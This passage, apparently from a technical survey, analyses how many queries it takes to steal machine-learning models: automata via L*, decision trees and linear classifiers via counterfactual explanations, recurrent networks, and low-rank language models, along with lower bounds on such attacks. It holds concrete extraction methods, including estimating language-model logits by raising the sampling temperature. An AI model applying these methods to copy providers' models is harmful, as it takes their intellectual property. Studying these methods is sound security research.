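With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, the learner runs up to 3,689 tests on the first conjecture, 4,383 on the second and 5,076 on the third. If the test inputs in the run above are random strings of ten letters, the first conjecture is wrong on 340 of the 1,024 possible strings, so it takes about three tests on average to find a counterexample. The counterexample is now ten letters long instead of three, but filling the table still takes no more than 50 membership queries. The second conjecture is correct, so the learner runs all 4,383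 tests on it, and these make up nearly all of the queries in the run.

For larger automata, testing conjectures can take more labels than learning from random examples. An automaton with 100 states may take 100 conjectures, and the hundredth requires 72,311 tests. If every wrong conjecture failed only near the end of its tests, the total would approach 3.8 million. By the same counting argument as for decision trees, about 634,000 random labels determine a good enough copy. However, finding a small automaton that fits them all is NP-hard in general, whereas L* builds its conjectures quickly. A more efficient test schedule could reduce the total, but no schedule can remove the factor 1/ε for every distribution, because Eisenberg's lower bound applies to learners that mix random and constructed inputs.

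Replacing equivalence queries with random tests also means that the learner may not identify the target exactly. With the four-digit codes, a real equivalence query for "always 0" returns the secret code, whereas 3,689 uniformly random tests have a 69% chance of missing it, in which case the learner accepts "always 0". Equivalence queries also cannot always replace random examples efficiently. Angluin shows that if the secret is a string of n bits, a number of random examples proportional to n is enough for PAC learning, but exact identification can take 2ⁿ − 1 equivalence queries if every conjecture must belong to the class.

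The guarantee also covers only the distribution the tests came from. Tests on ten-letter strings cannot reveal that a victim model starts to behave differently after the fiftieth letter. Anyone using the method therefore has to choose the test distribution carefully. *Bridging the Gap* (2024), a study of the Sancus security architecture, runs L# with exactly Angluin's schedule of tests and generates the test sequences with a purpose-built sampler that assembles attacks step by step.

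### Counterfactual explanations as queries

More informative answers can reduce the number of queries a learner needs. Many parsers indicate whether an invalid string could still become valid if more characters followed. Fernando and colleagues modified L* to use this information. They proved that their version makes fewer queries than L* for any language in which some strings cannot be extended into valid ones, which includes most languages of practical interest.

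Some prediction services also offer counterfactual explanations. A counterfactual explanation for an input x is a nearby input x′, ideally the nearest, that receives a different answer. For example, a rejected applicant might learn that the lender would have approved the loan if the applicant's income had been $2,000 higher. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, expect providers to offer more of these explanations because laws such as the EU's AI Act demand transparency. Each explanation gives an attacker a point on the boundary between two classes. If x′ is the nearest input with a different answer, the attacker also learns that every input closer to x has the same answer as x.

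Khouna and colleagues use these explanations to make exact copies of decision trees and of random forests, which combine the votes of many trees. They assume that the customer can restrict the search for a counterfactual to a chosen region of the input space. The customer starts with the whole space and requests the counterfactual nearest to its center. In their example, which has two features between 0 and 1, the counterfactual nearest to the center (0.5, 0.5) is (0.5, 0.4), so the victim model must have a split at 0.4 on the second feature. The customer cuts the space there and repeats the procedure in both parts. If a region contains no counterfactual, the victim model gives the same answer throughout it, so the customer labels the region with that answer and moves on.

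This last reply serves the same purpose as an equivalence query for one region, since it confirms that the answer there is always 1. The attack can therefore guarantee an exact copy without random tests. But it relies on the strong assumption that the customer can set the region. A service that only explains individual decisions doesn't give this confirmation.

To judge how efficient the attack is, Khouna and colleagues borrow competitive analysis from the study of robots that map unknown buildings. It compares the attacker's queries with those of an all-knowing attacker who already has the tree and only needs to prove that it is right. Suppose the tree has n different split values, with s_j of them on feature j. In the worst case, the splits cut the whole space into a grid of

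R = (s₁ + 1)(s₂ + 1)…(s_m + 1)

cells, where m is now the number of features. The attack then makes R queries to confirm the cells and R − 1 to find the cuts, or 2R − 1 in total. Khouna and colleagues put the all-knowing attacker's count at 2n + 1, so the competitive ratio is (2R − 1)/(2n + 1). With one split on each of two features, this is 7/5. With five splits on each of three features, it is 431/31, or about 14. With five splits on each of ten features, the attack could need over 120 million queries and the all-knowing attacker 101. (An all-knowing attacker who may choose regions freely could arguably skip the splits and confirm only the n + 1 leaves, which would make these ratios almost twice as large.)

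Khouna and colleagues prove that no attack that keeps dividing the space in this way has a better ratio, even if it queries a point other than the center of each region. This is because an adversary can arrange the tree so that the attack always finds the least useful split first. That split then cuts through regions where it makes no difference, and the attack has to explore both sides separately.

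The trees in the experiments were much easier to extract. On COMPAS, a set of criminal-justice records, the attack copied random forests of 5 to 100 trees exactly with 74 to 148 queries on average, although the forests had up to 9,151 nodes. The number of queries grew roughly as the 0.38th power of the number of nodes, because large forests contain much redundancy. But COMPAS has only five features, three of them binary, which keeps the grid small. For single decision trees, the attack usually needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than the path-tracing attack of Tramèr and colleagues, which relies on leaf identities. The advantage was smaller for large trees on the two data sets with more than 40 features.

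The experiments also included two attacks that train a substitute model on inputs and their counterfactuals. With 3,000 queries each, they reached 98% to 100% agreement on the COMPAS forests, but without proof that the copy was exact. In most of the tests, these attacks did better with approximate counterfactuals than with the nearest ones, probably because the approximate ones were more varied. An attacker therefore benefits from the nearest counterfactual only if the attack uses the fact that nothing nearer exists.

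*Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) considers a linear classifier that returns 1 if a·x ≥ b and −1 otherwise, where x has p features and a is the vector of weights. The paper shows that one counterfactual can reveal the victim model's whole boundary, depending on how the service measures distance.

The counterfactual x′ is the point where a ball growing around x first touches the boundary. With Euclidean distance the ball is round, so only one flat boundary can touch it at that point, and its weights are proportional to x′ − x. For example, if the boundary is 2x₁ − x₂ = 3, the input (3, 0) has the counterfactual (1.8, 0.6). Then x′ − x = (−1.2, 0.6), which is −0.6 times the true weights (2, −1). Substituting the counterfactual gives b = 2 · 1.8 − 0.6 = 3. One ordinary query then determines which side of the boundary belongs to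 which class. The equation-solving attack on logistic regression needs p + 1 confidence values for the same result.

Other distances produce balls with corners, and many different boundaries can touch a ball at the same corner. If the service measures distance by the largest change in any single feature, the ball around (3, 0) is a square and the counterfactual is (2, 1). This reveals one point on the boundary and the signs of the weights, but not their sizes. A second query, at (−1, 1), returns (1, −1), and the line through the two points is the true boundary, 2x₁ − x₂ = 3. In p dimensions the attacker needs p independent points on the boundary. Otto and colleagues give a method that normally finds them with p + 1 counterfactual queries and never needs more than 2p − 1. The same count applies if the service measures distance by adding up the changes in all the features. With 20 features,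 the attacker therefore normally needs 21 counterfactual queries under either of these distances, compared with one when the ball has no corners.

Both results assume that every feature can take any real value and that the service returns exact counterfactuals. A service that rounds its counterfactuals, or suggests only realistic changes, would reveal less with each answer.

Otto and colleagues also consider *robust* counterfactuals, which lie far enough beyond the boundary that changes of up to a size ρ don't reverse the new answer. Extraction then takes twice as many queries by their count, but all the additional ones are ordinary label queries. Their analysis assumes that the attacker knows ρ. Keeping ρ secret would not help the provider much if the distance is Euclidean, because the attacker can request a second robust counterfactual for an input from the other class. This one lies equally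 far beyond the boundary in the opposite direction, so the boundary runs midway between the two.

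## From learning automata to extracting recurrent networks and language models

L* requires only that its target accept or reject strings, so the target can be a neural network. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) applied L* to recurrent networks, which were then central to language processing. A recurrent network reads a string one symbol at a time and updates a state vector (a list of perhaps 100 numbers) after each one. A classifier then accepts or rejects the string based on the final vector. The network therefore resembles an automaton with a practically unlimited number of states. Weiss and colleagues wanted a small automaton that classifies strings as the network does, so that people could see what the network had learned.

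The network answers the membership queries directly. Equivalence queries are harder, because nobody can compare a network with an automaton on every string. Weiss and colleagues replaced the equivalence oracle with a second, rougher automaton. They divide the space of state vectors into regions, starting with a single one, and treat each region as a state. A search then feeds longer and longer strings to the network. For each string, it records the region where the network ends and the state where L*'s conjecture ends. Two kinds of conflict can interrupt the search:

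- The network and the conjecture classify a string differently. This string is a counterexample, and L* continues with it.
- Two strings u and v end in the same region but in different states of the conjecture. L*'s conjectures have no redundant states, so for some ending s the conjecture accepts one of the strings us and vs and rejects the other. The method runs both through the network. If the network disagrees with the conjecture on either string, that string is a counterexample. Otherwise the region contains vectors that behave differently, and the method splits it.

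If the search ends without a conflict, the method accepts the conjecture. Every counterexample it finds is real, but acceptance doesn't prove that the automaton is equivalent to the network, because a region may still be too coarse.

Only the membership queries would work through a prediction service. The regions require the state vectors, which a service does not reveal, so an outside attacker has to use random tests instead. Weiss and colleagues compared the two methods on two networks trained to recognize balanced parentheses in strings that also contain the 26 letters. With the regions, L* produced automata that agreed with the networks on 99.98% of the training strings and handled parentheses nested eight deep. With random tests and the same limit of 400 seconds, agreement was 87.12% for one network and 94.19% for the other, and the automata handled only two and three levels. The random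 tester tried up to 1,000 strings of each length, and deep nesting is rare in random strings. Among strings of 20 characters, only about 1 in 35,000 consists of three nested pairs and otherwise just letters.

The method worked best when a small automaton existed. For networks trained on seven standard test languages, whose automata have at most five states, it found each correct automaton in under two seconds. In 36 of 54 experiments with randomly generated automata, it recovered the exact language the network was trained on. It failed on a network trained to recognize email addresses. That network classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly but accepted "25.net" as an address. After 178 seconds, L* proposed an automaton with 134 states that did little better than chance on the training strings, and the next refinement timed out. The query bound for L* grows with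 the number of states, and a trained network may not correspond to any small automaton.

### Queries that return sampled text

A language model reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), called a prefix, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. It generates text by sampling one token at a time. The same prefix can lead to different continuations, so an attacker has to copy a probability distribution instead of a function with fixed answers. The usual error measure is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the original model and the copy assign to the same set of sequences.

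Kakade, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Hidden Markov Models Using Conditional Samples*, study two kinds of conditional query. In the weaker kind, the learner chooses a prefix h and receives a random continuation f, drawn with probability Pr[f | h]. In the stronger kind, the learner chooses both h and f and receives Pr[f | h]. The targets are hidden Markov models, an early type of language model. Each moves at random among S hidden states and emits a token at each step, with probabilities that depend only on the current state.

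Suppose a machine picks one of two coins at random and then keeps tossing it. One coin lands heads with probability 0.75 and the other with probability 0.25. After two heads, the machine is using the first coin with probability 0.9, so the next toss is heads with probability 0.7. The probability that the next toss is heads is 0.3 after two tails and 0.5 after one of each. A learner that worked like L* would need a separate state for each of these cases, and more states for longer prefixes. But the distribution after one head and one tail is exactly the average of the distributions after two heads and after two tails, for continuations of any length.

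The rank of a model captures this kind of redundancy. For a given prefix length, it is the rank of the matrix with a column for every prefix h, a row for every continuation f, and entries Pr[f | h]. This is the smallest number of columns needed to write all the others as weighted sums. For the coins the rank is 2 however long the prefixes are, and for a hidden Markov model with S hidden states it is at most S. A language model is low-rank if its rank is small at every prefix length.

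Some of these models can be learned without queries. The method in *A Spectral Algorithm for Learning Hidden Markov Models* (2008) uses only the first few tokens of sampled sequences. Kakade and colleagues explain that it fails for some models, including those with more hidden states than distinct tokens. One such model produces random bits, then a final bit that shows whether the number of 1s in a secret set of positions is odd. Noise sometimes flips this final bit. With 100 positions and 10% noise, a few hundred sequences contain enough information to identify the secret set, but researchers widely believe that no efficient algorithm can find it from random sequences.

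Conditional queries make the problem easy. The learner sends a prefix with a single 1 and samples the final bit 15 times, and the majority shows whether the position of the 1 belongs to the secret set. Repeating this for all 100 positions takes 1,500 queries and classifies every position correctly with a probability above 99%. As with decision trees, the queries reduce the computing time but not the amount of data needed.

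Kakade and colleagues proved two general results for sequences of length T and rank r. With exact probabilities, and for sequences of bits, the number of queries is polynomial in r, T, 1/ε and log(1/δ). With sampled continuations, the bound is

poly(r, T, O, 1/Δ, 1/ε, log(1/δ)),

where O is the number of different tokens and Δ is the *fidelity*, a spectral property of the distribution. Some hidden Markov models have exponentially small fidelity, and for these the bound is exponential. Liu and Moitra (2024), in *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*, removed this condition. Their algorithm copies any distribution of rank S with poly(S, O, T, 1/η) sampling queries, where η is both the allowed error and the failure probability.

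For each prefix length, the algorithm stores at most S prefixes. Weighted sums of their continuation distributions, with bounded weights, can approximate the distributions of nearly all other prefixes of that length. The stored prefixes correspond to the upper rows of L*'s table. In the coin example, the prefixes "two heads" and "two tails" would be enough. While the copy generates text, it represents the current prefix as a weighted sum of stored prefixes. After each token, it rewrites this sum using the stored prefixes that are one token longer.

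In L* this step is an exact match between two rows, but here the learner estimates everything from samples, so errors can compound. If each rewriting doubled the error, 100 tokens would multiply it by about 10³⁰. Liu and Moitra choose the new weights by a projection in Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. The projection itself never increases the copy's divergence from the true distribution, so the remaining errors add up instead of multiplying. Generating each token requires solving an optimization problem, but no further queries.

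### Low rank in the logarithms

Real language models do not have low rank in this sense. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) point out in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* that the likely continuations of one sampled prefix are practically impossible after another. For instance, the next sentence of a recipe hardly ever follows a court ruling. The columns of the matrix therefore barely overlap, so none is a weighted sum of the others.

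Taking logarithms of the probabilities can greatly reduce the rank. Suppose a model emits 20 random bits and then repeats them, copying each bit correctly with probability 99%. Each of the 2²⁰ possible prefixes has its own distribution over continuations, and the rank is 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. But the log probability of the next copied bit depends on only one of the 20 original bits, so a matrix of these logarithms has a rank of about 20.

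The entries of the new matrix are logits, defined here as the log probability of a token minus the average log probability of all tokens. Each row corresponds to a prefix h, and each column to a continuation f paired with a possible next token z. The entry is the logit of z after h followed by f. The rank of this matrix is the model's *logit rank*. A model has logit rank at most d exactly when a simple kind of recurrent network, whose state is a list of d numbers, can generate text with the same probabilities. In this network, each token multiplies the state by its own matrix, and the logits are weighted sums of the numbers in the state.

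Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, tested whether trained models come close to this by building such matrices for OLMo, Llama, Mamba and Gemma models with roughly one to seven billion parameters. The largest matrices had about 10,000 prefixes and 10,000 further pieces of text. A matrix's singular values measure how much each additional rank contributes, and the i-th singular value was roughly proportional to i^(−α), with α slightly above 1/2 for most models. When α is above 1/2, a fixed rank achieves a given relative accuracy however large the matrix is, but below 1/2 the required rank can grow in proportion to the matrix's size. The exponent was 0.536 for OLMo-7b and 0.374 for a one-billion-parameter OLMo model before any training, so the structure comes from training.

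Golowich and colleagues also used this structure to generate text. They wrote a prompt's row as a weighted sum of the rows for scrambled, meaningless prompts, then produced 15-token continuations of the real prompt by querying the model only on the meaningless ones. The results were closer to the model's own predictions than those of an earlier training checkpoint. To find the weights, though, they first had to query the model on the real prompt.

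The approximation improves very slowly as the rank rises. On OLMo2-1b, Golowich and colleagues found that the average error of the best approximation they computed fell roughly as d^(−0.1) for ranks d between 5 and 500. If this trend continues, halving the error would require a rank 1,024 times as large.

### Polynomial bounds at real sizes

Golowich and colleagues proved that a polynomial number of logit queries is enough to extract a model whose logit rank is exactly d, where a logit query sends a prefix and returns the log probability of every possible next token. Their later paper extends the result to models that only approximately have low logit rank, using an algorithm that resembles L* with random tests. The algorithm keeps a set of text pieces as columns, builds a copy of the victim model from them, and tests the copy on fresh samples from the victim. Each failed test supplies a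 new column, which adds a direction in a d-dimensional space, so tests can fail only about d times per sequence position, up to logarithmic factors.

The queries also stay fairly close to ordinary text. Each joins parts of two sequences sampled from the victim model, with at most one arbitrary token between them. This matters because a model that is close to low rank on typical text may be far from low rank on strings it would almost never produce. Golowich and colleagues note that the Liu-Moitra algorithm may query such strings.

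The new theorem covers a weaker version of the Kushilevitz-Mansour result on decision trees. Random input bits followed by the tree's answer form a small language model whose logit rank is at most the number of parity functions with nonzero weight.

Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the number of logit queries in the theorem is

T¹³ · d⁴ · O⁴ / ε⁴.

For sequences of 100 tokens, a logit rank of 100, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and an error of 0.1, the formula gives 10⁵⁸ queries. This is far fewer than the 10⁴⁹⁵ or so needed to query every possible prefix, but still more than any attacker could make. The campaign Anthropic reported involved 16 million exchanges. For very small models, the formula gives more queries than brute force requires. With sequences of ten bits and a logit rank of 10, it gives 1.6 × 10²², although querying all 1,023 prefixes would copy the model exactly.

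Doubling the sequence length multiplies this polynomial bound by 8,192, and doubling the rank multiplies it by 16. Because it is an upper bound, it doesn't rule out copying a language model with fewer resources. Golowich and colleagues ran a simplified version of the algorithm on TinyStories-8M, a very small model that writes children's stories. The rank-4,000 copy produced readable but clumsy sentences about a baby bear and a family in a big house.

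The theorem's assumption is a more serious obstacle than its query count. The average error of the low-rank approximation must be below d^(−9.5), and far below that for long sequences and large vocabularies. At the sizes above, the limit is about 10^(−110). Choosing a higher rank doesn't help, because the limit then falls much faster than the measured error, which shrinks only as d^(−0.1). The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the measured models. Golowich and colleagues list this gap as an open problem and are unsure whether the limit has to depend on d.

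An attacker also needs the logits, and some commercial services return only sampled tokens. Repeated sampling can estimate the logits, but the number of samples grows with e^(2λ), where λ is the size of the largest logit. For λ = 10, this factor is about 485 million. Some services let customers raise the temperature, which makes the token probabilities more equal. With a high enough temperature, the attacker can reduce λ to 1 and the factor to about 7, then scale the estimates back up. Golowich and colleagues left open whether sampling at a fixed temperature can also work with a polynomial number of queries.

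## The fewest queries that any attack can use

An attacker has to tell the victim model apart from every other function in the hypothesis class, and a limited number of answers can separate only so many functions. Suppose each answer has k possible values. Then q answers can form at most k^q different sequences, and an attack without random choices always ends in the same copy after the same sequence. To copy each of N functions exactly, it needs at least N sequences:

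k^q ≥ N, and therefore q ≥ log N / log k.

With two labels, the lower bound is log₂ N queries. Binary search attains it for thresholds, identifying one of 1,024 with ten queries. Random choices barely lower the bound, and *Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries* (Bshouty, 2017) gives log₂ N − 1 for learners that succeed with probability at least 3/4. For approximate copies, N counts only functions that differ from one another on more than a fraction 2ε of the inputs, because no copy can be within ε of two such functions. The lower bound for halfspaces comes from such a count.

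*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) estimates how many bits an attacker has to recover from a neural network. One example has 32 neurons and 25,120 parameters, each a 64-bit number. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise (the ReLU rule). Doubling a neuron's incoming weights and constant while halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged, so one parameter per neuron is redundant. That leaves 64 · (25,120 − 32) = 1,605,632 bits. (Reordering the neurons doesn't change the output either, but accounting for this removes at most 118 bits.) If all these networks count as different, an attack that receives one of two labels per query needs at least 1.6 million queries. If the service returns a 64-bit score instead, each query can reveal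 up to 64 bits and the bound falls to 25,088.

The bound falls because an answer with more possible values can rule out more functions at once. Suppose a linear regression model has an intercept and two weights, each a whole number from 0 to 9. If the attacker sends the input (10, 100) and the model returns 253, the intercept must be 3 and the weights 5 and 2. There are 1,000 such models and 1,000 possible answers, so the counting bound is one query, which this attack achieves. When coefficients and answers can be any real numbers, k is infinite and counting gives no useful bound. The d + 1 queries for general linear regression come from the number of unknowns instead.

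### A single positive input

The counting bound can also be far too low. In the n-bit version of the four-digit codes, each function returns 1 for one secret string s and 0 for all others. There are 2ⁿ such functions, so the counting bound with two labels is n queries, but Angluin proves that exact recovery takes 2ⁿ − 1 queries in the worst case.

In the proof, an opponent who hasn't yet chosen s answers 0 as long as at least two strings remain possible. Each query rules out at most one string, so two or more can remain after 2ⁿ − 2 queries, and the attacker cannot know which is right. The attack therefore needs 2ⁿ − 1 queries, which for n = 20 is 1,048,575 instead of 20. Random choices don't help much either. If s is uniformly random, an attacker who makes q different queries and then guesses succeeds with probability (q + 1)/2ⁿ, so even a 50% chance takes about half a million queries when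 n = 20.

Counting assumes each answer can split the remaining functions evenly. Here the answer is almost always 0, and when n = 20 the first query yields only about 0.00002 bits of information on average.

A larger class is also hard to copy exactly if, for each input, it contains a function that returns 1 only on that input. A decision tree with 20 leaves can check 19 bits and return 1 only if all of them match a secret pattern. No label-only attack can copy every 20-leaf tree exactly with fewer than 2¹⁹ − 1 = 524,287 queries, although the labels of about 2,600 random inputs are enough to determine a copy with 5% error. Similarly, an automaton with n + 2 states can accept a single string of length n, so L* could not learn automata efficiently from membership queries alone. Angluin describes a class of N functions that takes N − 1 queries even when the learner may use all six kinds of query.

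Approximate extraction of this single-point class is still trivial under the uniform distribution because, as with the four-digit codes, a copy that always returns 0 needs no queries and has an error of only 2⁻ⁿ. If the allowed error ε is even slightly below that, the attacker again needs all 2ⁿ − 1 queries. The copy that always returns 0 predicts nearly every answer correctly but contains no information about s, so its usefulness depends on what the attacker wants.

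### The extended teaching dimension

The number of queries that exact extraction takes depends on the structure of the class as well as its size. Suppose a teacher knows f and chooses labelled inputs that rule out every other function in the class. The teaching dimension, one measure of this structure, is the fewest inputs the teacher needs for the hardest f. For the single-point class it is 1, because the label of s alone rules out every other function.

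An attacker has no such teacher and may receive a long run of zeros, which fits "always 0" even though that function isn't in the class. *Generalized Teaching Dimensions and the Query Complexity of Learning* (Hegedüs, 1995) therefore extended the definition to functions outside the class. A *specifying set* for any function h is a set of inputs such that at most one function in the class agrees with h on all of them. Each h has a smallest specifying set, and the *extended teaching dimension*, ETD, is the size of the largest of these. For the single-point class, "always 0" needs 2ⁿ − 1 inputs, so ETD = 2ⁿ − 1.

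Every exact attack needs at least ETD queries in the worst case, because the answers can all match those of an h whose smallest specifying set has ETD queries. The attack can stop only when at most one function in the class fits the answers, and at that point its queries form a specifying set for h.

An attack that comes close to this limit keeps a list of the functions that still fit and repeats two steps, with a fraction α chosen in advance:

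1. If there is an input for which either answer would eliminate at least a fraction α of the list, query it.
2. Otherwise, let h be the majority vote of the list, as in the halving algorithm, and query a specifying set for h. If every answer matches h, at most one function is left and the attack is finished. If an answer differs from h, less than a fraction α of the list survives.

With α = 1/2, each round at least halves the list, so about ETD · log₂ N queries are enough. Bshouty sets α to roughly log₂(ETD)/ETD and obtains

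max(ETD, log₂ N) ≤ Q ≤ (ETD / log₂ ETD) · log₂ N + ETD,

where Q is the smallest possible number of membership queries in the worst case and ETD is at least 2. These bounds go back to Hegedüs and to Moshkov, who also constructed classes that need as many queries as the upper bound allows, up to a constant factor.

Four classes with 1,024 functions each show how much the answer can vary. The counting bound is ten queries for all of them.

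| Class | ETD | Lower bound | Queries needed | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A threshold among 1,023 ordered inputs | 2 | 10 | 10 | 22 |
| Any function on ten inputs | 10 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Two locks, each with one right code out of 32 | 32 | 32 | 62 | 96 |
| One lock with one right code out of 1,024 | 1,023 | 1,023 | 1,023 | 2,046 |

For the two locks, "no code works" has a specifying set of 32 inputs, because if all 32 codes fail on one lock, no function in the class fits. But the attacker has to find the codes for both locks, and may have to rule out 31 codes on each.

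In *From Exact Learning to Computing Boolean Functions and Back Again*, Goschin (2012) shows that ETD differs by at most one from the larger of two simpler quantities: the teaching dimension and the number of answers needed to prove that a function is outside the class. For the single-point class, teaching takes one input, but proving that "always 0" is not a member takes the answers to all 2ⁿ inputs. If "always 0" is added to the class, two inputs with the answer 1 are enough to prove that a function is outside it, but teaching "always 0" takes all 2ⁿ inputs.

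Researchers have also applied the idea to other kinds of learning. Lisa Hellerstein and colleagues used a related measure, the size of such proofs, to determine which classes a learner can identify with polynomially many membership and equivalence queries. Balcázar, Castro and Guijarro, in *A New Abstract Combinatorial Dimension for Exact Learning via Queries*, unified these measures in one definition that also covers subset and superset queries. According to *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014), Hanneke adapted the extended teaching dimension to bound label complexity in active learning.

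All of these bounds allow unlimited computing time. Bshouty reports that finding the smallest worst-case number of queries is NP-complete, even with a complete list of the functions and inputs. A simple greedy rule is to always query the input that splits the remaining functions most evenly. It uses at most ln N times as many queries as necessary, or 6.9 times for the classes in the table, and no polynomial-time method can guarantee a substantially better factor unless P = NP. The greedy rule's running time is polynomial in the length of the list, but for the network with 25,120 parameters, the list would have about 2^1,605,632 entries.

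### Networks that are hard to copy

The single-point class also fits inside small neural networks. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, use it to show that *functionally equivalent* extraction, in which the copy must give the same output as the victim model on every input, can be exponentially expensive. Their construction begins with three neurons that look at one feature x:

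T(x) = ReLU(x − a) − 2 · ReLU(x − m) + ReLU(x − b),

where m is the midpoint between a and b. The output rises from 0 at a to a peak at m, falls back to 0 at b, and is 0 everywhere else. Now build such a tent for each of k features, scale every tent to a height of 1, add them up, subtract k − 1 and apply another ReLU. The result can be positive only if all k features lie inside their intervals, since a single tent at 0 leaves a sum of at most k − 1. (The paper divides each tent by b − a, which gives a height of only 1/2 and an output of 0 everywhere for k ≥ 2. Dividing by half of b − a repairs the proof.)

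If each feature has p possible values, every value can have its own interval. This gives p^k networks, each positive for just one combination of values of the k features. A query that returns 0 rules out one network, so extraction takes on the order of p^k queries. With 8-bit pixels, p is 256, and four pixels require 12 neurons in the first layer and about 4.3 billion queries. At the $0.0001 per query that Amazon charged, this would cost about $430,000. Returning the full score instead of a label doesn't help, because the score is also exactly 0 outside the secret box, even though the counting bound for 64-bit scores would be a single query.

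As before, a copy that always returns 0 would be wrong on only one in 4.3 billion uniformly random inputs. The theorem therefore has little relevance to an attacker who only needs high agreement.

### When queries are cheap and computing is not

Jagielski and colleagues also prove that deciding whether two networks are functionally equivalent is NP-hard, even for someone who can read all their weights. The proof uses the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of a given set of numbers add up to a target. For example, the numbers might be 3, 5, 8 and 14 and the target 16. One network always returns 0. The other has four inputs, each 0 or 1, that select which numbers to add. It then applies a narrow tent function to the sum, which is positive at 16 and zero at every other whole number. The input (1, 1, 1, 0) selects 3, 5 and 8, so the second network returns a positive value and the two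 networks differ. If the target were 15, no selection would reach it, and the networks would be equivalent. For sets of hundreds of large numbers, no known method can always decide quickly whether a selection reaches the target.

If an attacker knows that the victim model is one of these two networks, and the two differ on some input, a single query is enough to tell them apart, but finding that input may take an infeasible amount of computing. For the secret-box networks, by contrast, choosing the next query and updating the list of candidates are easy, but no amount of computing reduces the number of queries needed.

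*Statistical-query* algorithms use data only through noisy averages, such as the share of inputs that have a certain feature and receive the label 1. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, largely works like this because it averages over batches of examples. Jagielski and colleagues cite a 2019 proof by Das and colleagues that the number of samples these algorithms need to learn a network with random weights grows exponentially with the network's depth. This limit applies to most attacks that train a substitute model.

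The result does not rule out other attacks with few queries. An attacker can learn the secret set behind a parity function one position at a time by querying inputs with a single 1. A statistical-query algorithm that uses averages over random inputs needs exponentially many samples, because those averages are nearly the same for almost every possible set. For a network with 25,120 parameters, about 22 million random labels are enough to determine a copy with 5% error, by the counting argument for finite classes, but it is hard to find a network that fits those labels.

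An attacker who copies a network by training also gets an imperfect copy. Jagielski and colleagues tested this on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, by repeating an extraction with the same labelled data but different random starting weights and data order. Agreement was 93.4% on test images and 60.2% on uniformly random inputs. When they matched both sources of randomness to the victim model's training, agreement rose only to 93.7% and 65.7% because of small variations in the graphics processor's arithmetic.

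Attacks that recover the weights directly avoid these obstacles by making assumptions about the victim model. The attack of Jagielski and colleagues requires a ReLU network with a single hidden layer, raw scores with 64-bit precision, and hidden neurons whose weight vectors are linearly independent. Because there is only one hidden layer, each neuron switches on along a flat boundary that runs through the whole input space. A random line crosses all of these boundaries, and the score has a kink at each crossing, so there is no small hidden box to search for. The tents violate the independence assumption because the three neurons in a tent have identical weights. The attack also compares scores at individual neighbouring inputs instead of using averages, so the statistical-query bound doesn't apply.

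Chen and colleagues' attack needs only hard labels, but they assume that the attacker knows the architecture and can send any real-valued input, and that the network has a single output. For d input features, their attack takes about d · 2ⁿ · log₂(1/ε) queries, where n is the total number of neurons and ε is the chosen precision. The attack on one hidden layer of h neurons takes on the order of dh queries.

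Computing time grows even faster in the hard-label attack, roughly as n · 2^(n² + n + k) for k hidden layers. With ten neurons in one layer, the factor 2ⁿ in the query count is 1,024, but the computing estimate is about 10³⁴ steps. The attack can be much faster in practice. On networks with up to 100,000 parameters, it finished within several hours on a single processor core. According to Chen and colleagues, a 2020 attack that used raw scores needed fewer queries than an earlier one but took exponential time, and Canales-Martínez and colleagues removed the exponential running time in 2024.

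## Linear classifiers worked out, with exact and with noisy answers

For d features with weights w, a linear classifier, or halfspace, returns

f(x) = sign(w·x).

A constant term can be treated as the weight of an extra feature that always equals 1. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number changes no answer, so only the direction of w matters, and the attacker is looking for a point on the unit sphere in d dimensions. If the copy's point is ŵ, the geometric error is ‖ŵ − w‖, which for small errors approximately equals the angle between them in radians. If inputs are spread evenly over all directions, the two models disagree on a fraction of them equal to the angle divided by π. A geometric error of 10⁻⁴ then means about three disagreements in 100,000 inputs.

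### One line search per feature

Lowd and Meek's attack on spam filters, which needs continuous features and one input from each class, measures the weights one at a time.

1. Change the features of the first input, one after another, to their values in the second. At some point the answer flips, and the feature changed last must have a nonzero weight. This takes at most d queries.
2. Use binary search on that feature to find the boundary, then step back from it by one unit.
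3. From this point, move along each of the other features by larger and larger distances until the answer changes, and use binary search to find where. The shorter the distance, the larger the weight.

Suppose a filter blocks a message if 4x₁ + 2x₂ − x₃ > 8. It blocks (3, 0, 0) and passes (0, 0, 0), so the first feature matters, and binary search finds the boundary at x₁ = 2. The attacker then moves to (1, 0, 0), one unit short of the boundary. From there, the answer changes when x₂ rises past 2 or when x₃ falls below −4. Raising x₁ by 1 therefore has the same effect as raising x₂ by 2 or lowering x₃ by 4, so the weights are in the ratio 4 : 2 : −1.

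Lowd and Meek prove that this finds every weight to within a factor of 1 + ε. Chandrasekaran and colleagues give the number of queries as order d · log(1/(aε)), where a is the smallest weight's share of the length of w. Small weights take more queries because the search has to move further along their features. If a feature has a millionth of the first feature's weight, the search must move a million units along it, which takes about 20 doublings before the binary search starts. Yet leaving this feature out of the copy would hardly change the geometric error.

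If the features are binary, an attacker can't vary them continuously, and it can be hard to find out whether a feature matters. Suppose the weights are 3, 5, 8, 14 and 0.5, and the filter blocks a message if the total exceeds 16. The last feature can change the verdict only if some of the other weights add up to exactly 16. Deciding whether they do is the subset-sum problem again, and Lowd and Meek used this to prove that finding out whether a binary feature can ever change the verdict is NP-complete.

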